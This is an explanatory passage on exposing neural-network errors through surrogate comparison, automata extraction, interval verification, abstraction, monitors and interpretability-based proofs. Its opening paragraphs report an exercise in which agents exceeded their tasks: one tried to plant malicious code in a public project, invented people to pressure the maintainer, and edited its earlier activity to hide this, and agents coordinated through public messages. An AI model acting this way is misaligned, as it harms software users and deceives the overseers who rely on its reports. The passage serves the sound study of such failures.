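The overall figure combines models that differed widely, and Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of its runs. The figure also leaves out what the agents did. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. A count of runs would give this run the same weight as one in which an agent merely opened an irrelevant web page.

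The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed by permitted means, but other agents broke the limits even with correct instructions. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, even if the runs are independent. These runs may not have been independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

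## Can comparing a network with its description expose its errors?

A description that leaves out a failure can still help someone find it. "The nearer the obstacle, the harder it brakes" predicts a force of about 0.6 at 40.02 metres, where the braking network gives almost none. An engineer who noticed this disagreement would investigate and find that the network is wrong, since a car should brake as described.

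If two models answer yes or no and disagree, exactly one of them has the wrong answer. (With three or more possible answers, both can be wrong.) If they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. The number of disagreements is therefore

network's errors + surrogate's errors − 2 × shared errors.

A surrogate with perfect fidelity makes the same mistakes as the network, so comparing the two would reveal none of them, although someone might still spot a mistake by reading the surrogate's rules. The most useful surrogate for a comparison is accurate and makes different mistakes from the network.

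### A tree for two models

A list of thousands of disagreements is hard to learn from. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) summarises the disagreements between two classifiers as a short set of rules. The method needs only the models' outputs on a sample of inputs, not the true answers.

The method builds a joint surrogate tree, which approximates both models at once. The models share the tests at the top of the tree and have separate branches further down. Suppose both models report a compressor fault when the pressure is below 8 and the oil is above a certain temperature, which is 70 degrees for model A and 66 for model B. The tree starts with the shared test "pressure below 8". After that, one more split is enough to reproduce either model's answers exactly, so the method gives each model its own branch. It then looks for pairs of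 leaves, one from each branch, that have different labels and can apply to the same input. Here it finds one pair, which gives the rule "the models differ if the pressure is below 8 and the oil is between 66 and 70 degrees".

The rules can be wrong because the tree only approximates the two models. Haldar and colleagues measured the rules' precision, the share of flagged inputs on which the models differ, and their recall, the share of inputs on which the models differ that the rules flag. The table shows four of their comparisons between a neural network and another model, using trees at most six tests deep.

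| Data | Other model | Inputs on which the models differ | Precision | Recall | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Boosted trees | 20% | 96% | 88% | 18 |
| Bank marketing | Boosted trees | 26% | 70% | 67% | 23 |
| Income | Decision tree | 8% | 46% | 16% | 17 |
| Waveforms | Random forest | 11% | 10% | 2% | 9 |

On the waveform data, the rules missed 98% of the differences and were no more precise than flagging inputs at random. This is probably because each leaf takes the majority answer of the model it describes, so differences scattered thinly across many leaves never show up. The method works best when the models differ over large, simple regions, which rare failures seldom occupy.

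Using two separate trees found more of the differences, but describing them took an average of 337 rules, compared with 21 for the joint tree. Haldar and colleagues' method can also split the leaves in the flagged regions further. This raised precision by an average of 11% but lowered recall by 15%, so it suits someone who wants fewer false leads and can accept missing more differences.

A simpler approach is to label every input "same" or "different" and fit one ordinary tree to those labels, as DeltaXplainer does in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023). In tests by Haldar and colleagues, such a tree usually had a lower combined score for precision and recall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Such a tree also doesn't show how each model reaches its answer.

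The two models can also be old and new versions of the same model. Haldar and colleagues compared an advertising model before and after a correction for bias. The old model already overestimated how many people who didn't own their homes would respond to an advert. The joint tree showed that the correction had made this worse for those outside the ages of 25 to 34, because the new model predicted responses from them where the old one had not.

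The rules are readable only if the inputs mean something to a person, as age and income do. Haldar and colleagues leave images and text as an open problem. *VERBA* (2025) uses a language model to describe the differences between two classifiers in sentences rather than rules, but these descriptions still need to be checked against the models.

### A second opinion on the metro compressor

Deé-Lukács and colleagues used such a comparison to look for errors in their neural network for a metro compressor. Their surrogate was a decision tree fitted to the true labels instead of the network's outputs, so it assessed the compressor separately from the network. Faulty samples started with ten times the weight of healthy ones, and each retraining multiplied the weight of missed faults by 1.5. A fault that the tree kept missing could eventually count several hundred times as much as a healthy sample.

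The table sorts all 303,390 samples by the two models' answers and the true label.

| Network | Tree | True label | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | Healthy | 292,282 |
| Fault | Fault | Fault | 5,955 |
| Fault | Healthy | Healthy | 47 |
| Healthy | Fault | Fault | 90 |
| Healthy | Fault | Healthy | 3,736 |
| Fault | Healthy | Fault | 1 |
| Fault | Fault | Healthy | 1,279 |
| Healthy | Healthy | Fault | 0 |

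The network and the tree agree on 98.7% of the samples and disagree on 3,874. The tree is wrong in 3,737 of the disagreements. The network is wrong in the other 137, with 47 false alarms and 90 missed faults.

An engineer who checked every disagreement would therefore find a network error only about once in 28 checks, but the rate depends heavily on whether the network or the tree reports the fault. When only the network reports a fault, it is wrong in 47 of 48 cases. When only the tree reports one, the network is wrong in 90 of 3,826 cases, or one in 43. That is still far more often than in a random check of the samples that the network calls healthy, of which only one in 3,290 is really a fault.

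The network and the tree never missed the same fault, so comparing them exposes every fault the network missed. But the comparison exposes fewer than 4% of the network's false alarms, because the tree repeated 1,279 of the 1,326. Deé-Lukács and colleagues found these shared errors only because they had the true labels. They noticed that readings of one variable, H1, were mostly low in these samples, and that several other variables showed a similar pattern. Both models had learned from the same data, which may explain the shared errors. The analysis assumes that the labels are correct. If a fault began before its recorded start, some of the shared "false alarms" could be early warnings.

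The tree catches so many faults because it reports faults so often. Of its 11,060 fault reports, 5,015 (45%) are false, compared with 18% of the network's. An engineer who spent one minute checking each sample where only the tree reports a fault would need about 64 hours to find the 90 samples where the network missed a real one. A less sensitive tree would reduce this work, but it might also miss some of the faults that the network misses, and comparing the two would not reveal those. The 90 samples may also represent fewer than 90 separate faults, because the readings come from one machine over time and a single fault can last for many readings.

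When every sample has a true label, engineers can list all 1,416 of the network's errors without a second model. Disagreements are more useful on new readings that nobody has labelled, such as those from a train in service. The researchers also used the labelled errors to describe where the network makes errors, by fitting rules to the 137 samples. The rule with oil-temperature landmarks at 66.6 and 70.225 degrees covers oil between those temperatures combined with low pressure at two points in the system. Engineers could collect more data under those conditions or add a safeguard. Deé-Lukács and colleagues recommend ranking such regions by both the number of errors and the harm an error would cause in the whole system.

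### Questioning a network that reads sequences

Trees need inputs with a fixed meaning, which the symbols in a sequence don't have. A recurrent network updates a list of numbers, its state, after reading each symbol in a sequence. After the last symbol, it accepts or rejects the sequence. A finite-state machine is a natural surrogate because it also moves from state to state as it reads, though it has only a limited number of states. For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can check whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s.

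Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build such a machine by questioning the network. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which works as follows:

1. It asks the network about short sequences. These are membership queries. A network that checks for an even number of 1s accepts the empty sequence, rejects "1" and accepts "11".
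2. It proposes the smallest machine that fits all the answers so far, which here has two states.
3. It asks whether the machine and the network agree on every sequence. This is an equivalence query.
4. If they don't, it needs a counterexample, a sequence on which they differ. It uses the counterexample to build a larger machine and repeats the process.

An equivalence query covers infinitely many sequences, so nobody can answer it by trying each one. Weiss and colleagues instead divide the network's possible states into cells, starting with one cell that contains them all. Their program then follows sequences through the cells and the proposed machine at the same time, looking for conflicts.

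Suppose the empty sequence and "1" lead to the same cell but to different states of the machine, which accepts the empty sequence and rejects "1". Either the machine or the division into cells is then wrong, and the program runs both sequences through the network to find out which. If the network classifies either sequence differently from the machine, that sequence is a counterexample. If the classifications match for both, the cell is too coarse and the program splits it. Sometimes two states of the machine produce different results only after further symbols, in which case the program adds those symbols to both sequences before running them.

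Most splits add one cell, but the first can create about a thousand, because with very few cells the program might accept a tiny machine that is wrong. Older methods fixed the cells in advance. One of them halved the range of every number in the network's state, which gives 2⁵⁰ cells even for the smallest network in these experiments. It often produced unfinished machines with more than 60,000 states.

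Every counterexample is real, because the program checks it on the network. But if the program finds no conflict, the machine and the network may still differ. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on randomly generated rules that machines with five or ten states can follow exactly. The program recovered the intended rule for 36 of them. For another network, trained on a five-state rule, it accepted a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

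### Errors behind perfect scores

The searches also found mistakes in the three networks in this table, which had perfect scores on both their training and test data.

| What the network should accept | Training and test sequences | A sequence it wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 and 2,000 | 25.net |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them | 20,000 and 2,000 | aca11 |
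| Simple lists in square brackets | 20,000 and 2,000 | [S, |

The string "25.net" has no @ sign, so it isn't an email address. The researchers had made most of their invalid examples by changing valid addresses in a few places, which may rarely produce a string this short. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexamples for this network, apart from one that the researchers had supplied at the start.

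In the digits task, the program took 9.5 seconds to propose a machine that followed the intended rule exactly. The machine was short and matched the network on all 22,000 training and test sequences. The program kept searching and, 85 seconds later, found "aca11", a sequence the network accepts even though it contains none of the digits 2 to 5. An engineer might well have stopped before then and concluded that the network had learned the rule.

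A fourth network, which checked for balanced brackets, classified all 44,697 of its training sequences correctly. The intended rule has no limit on nesting, so no finite-state machine can follow it completely. The program proposed machines that handled deeper and deeper nesting, and each counterexample added another level. Then it found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. Random sampling reached only depth two in the same time and never found such a sequence.

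A counterexample shows that the machine and the network differ, but not which of them is wrong about the task. Three of the seven counterexamples the program generated for the email network were the network's mistakes, and the other four were the machine's. The researchers could sort them because they knew the exact rule for a valid address. Nobody has such a rule for whether an essay is persuasive or a medical answer is safe, so a person would have to judge each counterexample.

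A large machine can also be a warning. L* adds a state only when the network's outputs require one, so a large machine means the network's behaviour is complicated. When the researchers stopped the program, the machine for the digits network had 118 states and the one for the list network had 441, although the intended rules need only a few. Such machines are too large to read, and some are also inaccurate. After about three minutes, the email network's machine had 134 states and was barely better than guessing on the training data, but the counterexamples found with it were still valid.

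Engineers can direct the search towards a particular requirement. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) checks each proposed machine against a stated property while L* is still running. This found misclassified inputs faster than either random sampling or extracting a complete machine and checking it afterwards. It also often found a loop in the machine that produced a family of errors. For example, if a network wrongly accepts "ab", "abab" and "ababab", a loop that repeats "ab" can describe all three and predict more.

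### Pictures and language models

*Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning*, published in 2021, extends the approach to networks that don't read sequences. The researchers turned each picture of a handwritten digit into a sequence of 28 numbers. They labelled each pixel 0 or 1 according to its brightness, then counted the 1s in each of the picture's 28 rows. All pictures with the same sequence form a cell.

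The network had to recognise the digit 1 and scored above 98% on every measure. The best extracted machine was 90.2% accurate, about the same as a machine that always answered "no", because only about a tenth of the pictures show a 1. Only 55% of the pictures that the extracted machine accepted showed a 1. One version had 949 states, and extraction took about eight hours on average. Because the network was so much more accurate, nearly every disagreement an engineer found between the two would be the machine's error.

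The row counts cause part of the problem. When the researchers rearranged the pixels within every row, which leaves the counts unchanged, the network's answer changed for 8.6% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The network may therefore accept some pictures that fit a sequence of counts and reject others. The program tries several pictures that fit the counts and takes the majority answer, which hides any exceptions.

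Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues search for counterexamples without needing to look inside the network. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, they use the proposed machine to choose test sequences. According to *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025), Zhang and colleagues extracted finite-state machines from transformers in 2024.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, also work with transformers, using only their yes-or-no answers. Their surrogate is a grammar that can describe nested brackets to any depth. They answer the i-th equivalence query by testing

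n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random inputs. If none of them reveals a difference, the program accepts the surrogate. The probability that it ever accepts one that disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of inputs is then at most δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first query takes 369 tests and the tenth takes 993. The formula is close to the rule of three, since ln(1/0.05) is about 3, and the second term allows for the extra chances of a mistake when the program checks repeatedly. The guarantee has the same weakness as any random test, because a dangerous input can easily belong to the 1%.

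They also found a flaw in an earlier method for extracting such grammars. The method assumed that the network would reject every sequence with mismatched brackets, so it tested only balanced ones. A network that accepts every sequence would therefore pass every test and appear to have learned to recognise balanced brackets perfectly.

da Silva and Yovine put the missing questions to the network and record each mismatched sequence it accepts as a "witness". One witness is enough to prove that no grammar of this kind describes the network, while finding none is weaker evidence, because the program asks about only some of the mismatched sequences. For one transformer trained on a single kind of bracket, the old questions led to a machine with 2 states, and adding the new ones led to a machine with up to 53. The two versions still gave the same answers on all the balanced sequences in a random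 sample, so testing only on balanced sequences would not have shown the difference.

These transformers only accept or reject sequences made from a small set of symbols. L* needs at least one query for every combination of a state and a symbol, so a machine with 100 states and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take at least five million queries. A language model also gives a probability for each possible next token rather than accepting or rejecting a sequence.

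### What a comparison can miss

The methods need different kinds of access and miss different errors:

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tree (Haldar and colleagues) | Both models' outputs on a sample, and inputs a person can interpret | Shared errors, and differences that are small or scattered |
| Sensitive second model (Deé-Lukács and colleagues) | True labels to train on, and time to check false alarms | Shared errors |
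| Finite-state machine with cells (Weiss and colleagues) | The network's internal states, a small set of symbols, and a way to judge counterexamples | Errors in parts of the network's behaviour that the search doesn't reach |
| Grammar with random tests (da Silva and Yovine) | Yes-or-no answers, a small set of symbols, and a way to judge counterexamples | Errors that are rare among the random tests |

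Comparing a network with its description exposes an error that only the network makes, provided the engineers try the right input. Comparing the braking network with the engineer's sentence at every tenth of a metre, for example, would miss the gap between 40.0 and 40.1 metres. If the description contains the same error as the network, the two agree, and the engineers won't find the error this way however many inputs they try.

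## Can a description be built that cannot hide an error?

A sound over-approximation includes everything the network can do and perhaps more. If it contains no violation of a stated property, the network cannot violate that property on any input. Unlike a comparison, this method doesn't depend on choosing the right test.

An under-approximation includes only behaviours that the network really shows, but may omit some. A record of test runs is an example. Any failure in it is real, but if it contains none, the network may still fail on untested inputs. A surrogate fitted to samples can omit real behaviours and add false ones, so finding a failure in the surrogate, or finding none, does not establish whether the network fails.

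| Description | If it contains a violation | If it contains no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | The network may or may not have one | The network has none |
| Under-approximation | The network has one | The network may still have one |
| Fitted surrogate | The network may or may not have one | The network may still have one |

### Carrying intervals through a network

The simplest way to build an over-approximation is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. Take a network with two rectified linear units,

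y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) and x can be anything from 0 to 2. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is never negative. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The smallest possible difference is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2.

The true range is 0 to 1, because y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. The interval from −1 to 2 contains the true range, so it is sound, but it also contains negative values that the network never produces. An output of −1 would require x to be 0 in the first unit and 2 in the second. Interval arithmetic raises this false alarm because it doesn't record that both units receive the same x.

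The remedy is refinement, which makes the description more detailed where it is too coarse. Here it is enough to split the input range at 1 and repeat the calculation on each side:

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

Neither range for y contains a negative number, so two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

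Proving that y never exceeds 1 is harder. If the engineer cuts the right-hand side into pieces of width w, interval arithmetic gives a range from 1 − w to 1 + w on each piece. Narrower pieces bring the upper bound closer to 1, but it never reaches 1. A program that tracks formulas instead of ranges can finish the proof immediately, because when x is between 1 and 2, neither unit's sum is negative, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

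### Why the braking gap fails the check

The braking network can be written as

Force = 1 − d/100 − 23.99·ReLU(d − 40) + 47.98·ReLU(d − 40.025) − 23.99·ReLU(d − 40.05).

The last three terms create the gap and cancel one another beyond 40.05 metres. Suppose the force must be at least 0.5 for every obstacle within 45 metres. The force in this range is at least 0.55 outside the gap, but it is zero at 40.025 metres. Any sound description must include that zero, so it will fail the check however coarse it is.

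The first alarm doesn't show where the problem is, or even whether there is one. A program can check by halving the range from 0 to 45 metres, discarding any half in which the force is provably at least 0.5, and repeating with the rest. After ten rounds, the remaining pieces are 4.4 centimetres wide, and running the network on a few distances inside them produces a real failure.

This takes about 20 checks if the program carries formulas, while random tests between 0 and 45 metres would need about 900 attempts on average to hit the gap. Plain intervals don't capture how the three steep terms cancel, so clearing the distances just beyond the gap with them would take thousands of pieces.

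Whether a check catches the gap depends on the property it tests. A check that the force always lies between 0 and 1 would miss it, because the force stays in that range. The check used for certified monotonic networks would catch it, since the force rises with distance at the far edge of the gap.

### Merging units in a collision-avoidance network

Splitting the inputs takes much more computation when there are many of them. Cutting each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) instead simplify the network, building a smaller one whose output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output always stays below a limit, so does the original's. Adding a few units can also put many properties that involve several outputs into this form.

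Their program first sorts the units in each hidden layer by whether raising a unit's value would raise or lower the final output, and by whether its outgoing weights are positive or negative. Many units have mixed effects, so the program replaces each of these with up to four copies and divides its outgoing connections among them so that every copy has a consistent effect. The new network can have up to four times as many hidden units, but it computes exactly the same function.

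The program then merges units of the same type within a layer. If higher values raise the output, the merged unit takes the larger of the two weights on each incoming connection. If higher values lower the output, it takes the smaller. In both cases its outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. For example, let a and b be inputs between 0 and 1, and take

y = 2·ReLU(a − b) + 3·ReLU(2a − 4b).

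Raising either unit raises y. The larger incoming weights are 2 for a and −1 for b, and the outgoing weights add up to 5, so the merged version is

ȳ = 5·ReLU(2a − b).

The highest value of y is 8, at a = 1 and b = 0, where the merged network gives 10. If the limit is 12, the merged network is enough to prove that y stays below it. If the limit is 9, the solver reports a = 1 and b = 0 as a violation. The program then runs the original network on this input and gets 8, which is below the limit, so the violation is a false alarm.

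After a false alarm, the program separates a unit from its merged group and tries again. It chooses the unit whose incoming weights and value changed the most in the merger. In the worst case it undoes every merger, so the process always ends if the underlying solver does.

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden units and uses the positions, speeds and directions of two aircraft to score five pieces of advice: strong left, weak left, strong right, weak right or clear of conflict. The system selects the advice with the lowest score. They compared Marabou, an existing verification program, with a version that merges units first, and allowed 20 hours per query.

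| | Two set properties on each network | Small changes to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 17.7 hours | 15 seconds |
| Median time with merging | 17 minutes | 0.03 seconds |

A solved query ends in either a proof or a real violation. The times cover only the queries that both versions solved. The set properties concern the system's rules, such as advising "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. The other queries test whether changing the inputs by up to 0.1 could make the second-best advice win. On these, merging was far faster when it finished, but it left 95 queries unfinished, compared with 7 for Marabou alone, so an engineer with a deadline might reasonably run both.

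A version with merged units can be faster to check even when it is larger than the original network. In the queries about set properties, the version that settled the question had 385 units on average, compared with 310 in the original (including inputs and outputs). Elboher and colleagues suggest that it was still easier to check because many of the original units remained merged. Merging as much as possible almost always worked better than merging cautiously, contrary to their expectations.

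*DeepAbstract* (2020) reduces a network by grouping units that behave similarly on sample inputs, and shows how to transfer proofs from the reduced network back to the original. These reduced networks help solvers, but a person reading one would still see a list of weights.

### How far verification reaches

ACAS Xu remains a standard test and was one of 25 sets of problems in the 2025 verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Seven programs completed the evaluation. The winner, α,β-CROWN, carries linear formulas through the network and splits the problem where the resulting bounds are too loose. SobolBox, which came last, relies on sampling, and its developer describes its "no violation" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

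The networks in the competition varied greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Classify sentences represented by 30 numbers |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advise an aircraft how to turn |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Classify small pictures |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Classify photographs |

A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that anyone can verify it fully. Each question about VGGNet16 concerned one particular photograph, with changes ranging from a single pixel to small changes across the whole picture. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, the language model in the addition experiment, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as those transformers. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification "an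 open problem". *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next competition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition gave 10 points for a correct answer and took away 150 for a wrong one. When two programs disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply an input, which the organisers ran through the network. This makes a counterexample easy to check, but not a claim that none exists. Some verifiers now produce proofs that a separate program can check, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) extends this to verification with simplified networks.

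Before any of these programs can run, someone has to write the property as a formula. This can be done when the inputs and outputs are measurements. In one competition problem, a network estimates how long an aircraft part will last, and the estimate must stay within a given range whenever the sensor readings are within theirs. Another problem requires a larger input to produce a larger output.

Pictures are harder to specify because no simple formula defines "a car ten metres away". One benchmark avoids needing such a formula by joining two networks. The first creates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the request. A proof would still hold if the first network drew the car at the wrong distance and the second mistook that distance for the requested one.

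Nobody has a formula for "the agent stays within its task". An engineer could prove a narrower claim, such as that a program never contacts addresses outside a list, but the agent might still do harm through an address on the list.

### Working backwards from an output

Most verifiers start with a set of inputs and calculate which outputs are possible. In *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019) instead start with an output and ask which inputs lead to it, for example "What makes the cart go left?" The exact set of such inputs, called the pre-image, can consist of an exponential number of pieces, so the researchers calculate two simpler sets, one certain to contain the pre-image and one certain to lie inside it.

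Their program works from the last layer to the first. At each layer it looks for a simple region that contains every point leading to the chosen output but excludes a sample of points known to lead elsewhere. A solver checks that the region hasn't left out any point that leads to the chosen output. If the check fails, the program uses the counterexample to adjust the region. The excluded points keep the region from growing too large to be useful.

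A small example shows how such a description can expose an error. A network trained to identify which quarter of a square contains a point was right on 99.65% of the test data. The inner set for the third quarter included some points outside that quarter. The network answers "third quarter" for every point in the inner set, so its answers for those outside points are proven mistakes.

The researchers also used this approach on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. Two inequalities joined by "or" describe the set of inputs that might make the network push left. Each inequality bounds a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Calculating the set took less than five minutes. A controller that used these inequalities instead of the network also achieved a perfect score of 200.

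The perfect score is only a test result, but the description also supports a proof about the network itself, whereas VIPER's proofs were about its trees. The researchers proved that if the position, speed, angle and angular speed are all within 0.1 of zero, the pole's angular speed will be within 0.5 of zero one step later. They checked every state in which the network might push left, assuming that it does, and then did the same for pushing right. The outer sets may include a few states where the network pushes the other way, so the proof may cover more cases than it needs to.

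For a tighter limit of 0.3, they used the inner sets and found a starting state from which the angular speed reaches 0.31. This is a real violation because the network takes the stated action everywhere in an inner set. The proof covers a single step of a simulated cart, so it doesn't show that the pole stays up.

In another test, the researchers built a warning system for a simulated swimming robot with three segments. The system receives eight readings, each with an error of up to 0.1, and must warn if the true state could make the network apply a high torque. It checks whether any state within 0.1 of the readings lies in the outer set. The check took 0.14 seconds on average over 50 inputs. Within the range it was built for, the system cannot miss a dangerous reading, but it may give false warnings.

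The inequalities are short because the controllers are simple. Calculation time rose almost linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with the number of units per layer, so the method cannot easily scale to wide networks. Weighted sums are also hard to interpret, even when there are only two.

### Answers at a chosen level of detail

*Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) turns a sound description into words. The program answers questions such as "When do you move at low speed?" or "What do you do when you are close to the target?" It covers the inputs with boxes, uses interval arithmetic to find each box's possible outputs, and keeps every box that could match the question. It divides boxes that need more detail, then describes the remaining boxes with terms from a prepared list, such as "pole angle high". It gives numerical ranges for any box that no term fits.

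A formal answer from Fanoos may include extra situations but is designed never to leave out a relevant one. The user can then ask for a more or less abstract version, and the program changes the size of the boxes.

Suppose an engineer asks Fanoos when the braking network brakes with a force below 0.1. The correct answer is beyond 90 metres and inside the gap. Fanoos could report both regions if it used small boxes, but with large boxes it might report "from 40 metres upwards". This answer is sound because it includes the gap, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the network brakes weakly for distant obstacles, and so wouldn't notice the error.

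Even in the detailed answer, the gap would come last. Fanoos sorts the parts of its answer mainly by how much of the relevant input space each one covers by itself, and the gap is two hundred times narrower than the region beyond 90 metres. An engineer looking for failures might prefer to sort by possible harm.

Fanoos also offers answers about what "usually" happens, but it bases these on samples, so they could leave out the gap completely.

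Bayani and Mitsch tested the program on a controller for a double pendulum and on a polynomial model of computer use, using more than 130 randomly generated conversations. The table shows the median change in the answer after each request.

| Request | System | Boxes | Separate parts of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More abstract | Computer use | −8,678 | −7.5 |
| More abstract | Double pendulum | −16 | −2.5 |
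| Less abstract | Computer use | +8,417.5 | +7 |
| Less abstract | Double pendulum | +2 | +2 |

The program therefore changed the level of detail in the right direction. No people took part, so the results don't show whether anyone found the answers easier to understand. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, named concepts slowed readers down, which gives some reason for caution.

### Warning about unfamiliar inputs

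An abstraction can also help while a network is in use. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) give a classifier a monitor that can respond "do not know". To build it, they run the network on its training data and record the values of the units in a layer near the output. For each class, they group similar values and draw the smallest box around each group. When the network classifies a new input, the monitor checks whether the layer's values lie in one of the boxes for the predicted class, and gives a warning if they don't.

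In one of their examples, the layer has two units. The training inputs of one class give the first unit values from 0 to 0.04 and the second unit values from 0.27 to 0.39. If the network assigns a new input to this class with values of 0.20 and 0.35, the monitor rejects the answer because 0.20 is outside the first unit's range. The check takes only two comparisons per unit for each box, so it needs much less computation than a proof.

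These boxes over-approximate the values seen in training, not everything the network can do. The monitor never rejects an input that the researchers used to build it, but the network can still give the wrong answer for an input inside a box. Larger boxes give fewer false warnings but miss more unfamiliar inputs.

Such a monitor could catch an error in the braking network. Suppose a force of 0.5 again separates "hard" from "soft" braking, and the monitor records the units that create the gap. One of these units outputs d − 40 when the distance d is above 40 metres. For correctly classified examples of soft braking, which lie between 50 and 100 metres, it outputs between 10 and 60. At 40.02 metres the network wrongly outputs soft braking, but this unit outputs only 0.02, which is outside that range, so the monitor gives a warning.

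The monitor would miss a similar gap at 70 metres. The network should brake softly at that distance, so a drop from 0.3 to zero doesn't change the class. The units that create the gap would also have values inside the box, between their values for soft braking at shorter and longer distances. The monitor detects values that are unusual for a class, which may or may not accompany a dangerous output.

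### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers test accounts of language models by swapping internal states, but they can also base a proof on such an account. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The task has only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could calculate each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

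In these models, attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, so the largest usually gets most of the weight, and the model then copies it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to shorten the proof. They showed that if the model is right on every sequence of four numbers with at most three different values (the largest, the last and one other), it is right on all sequences of four numbers. This reduces the number of cases to check from about 64⁴ to about 64³.

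Even shorter proofs avoid checking all these combinations by treating parts of the model separately and assuming the worst wherever the explanation doesn't determine what a part does. The researchers tried 102 versions in all. The table shows five, with the average accuracy each guarantees.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
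| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, with a correction | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Use coarser approximations for two parts | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The explanation made the second proof about four million times shorter than the first, while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The models' actual accuracy stayed the same throughout.

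The correction in the third proof addresses the same problem that caused the false alarm in the interval example. When two parts of a calculation depend on the same number, their separate worst cases may occur at different values of that number. The correction moves most of the shared effect into one part before finding the worst cases, which doubles the guarantee.

A better explanation also gives a stronger guarantee. Some proofs approximate attention with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more weight. Proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy in models where this pattern accounted for more of the attention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to assess any account of a network's mechanism, because they measure how accurate the account is and how much it simplifies.

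However, at a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof doesn't identify them. To rule out a particular dangerous answer, the researchers would have to prove a property that holds for every input.

It is also unclear how to extend these proofs to larger models. The transformers had only a single layer and no perceptrons, yet when the researchers approximated each of the matrices that determine attention separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, making the guarantee worthless. In practice, small errors in different parts of a network often don't add up in the worst way, but there may be no short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could assume typical errors instead of the worst ones. This would give tighter estimates, but they would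 no longer be proven.
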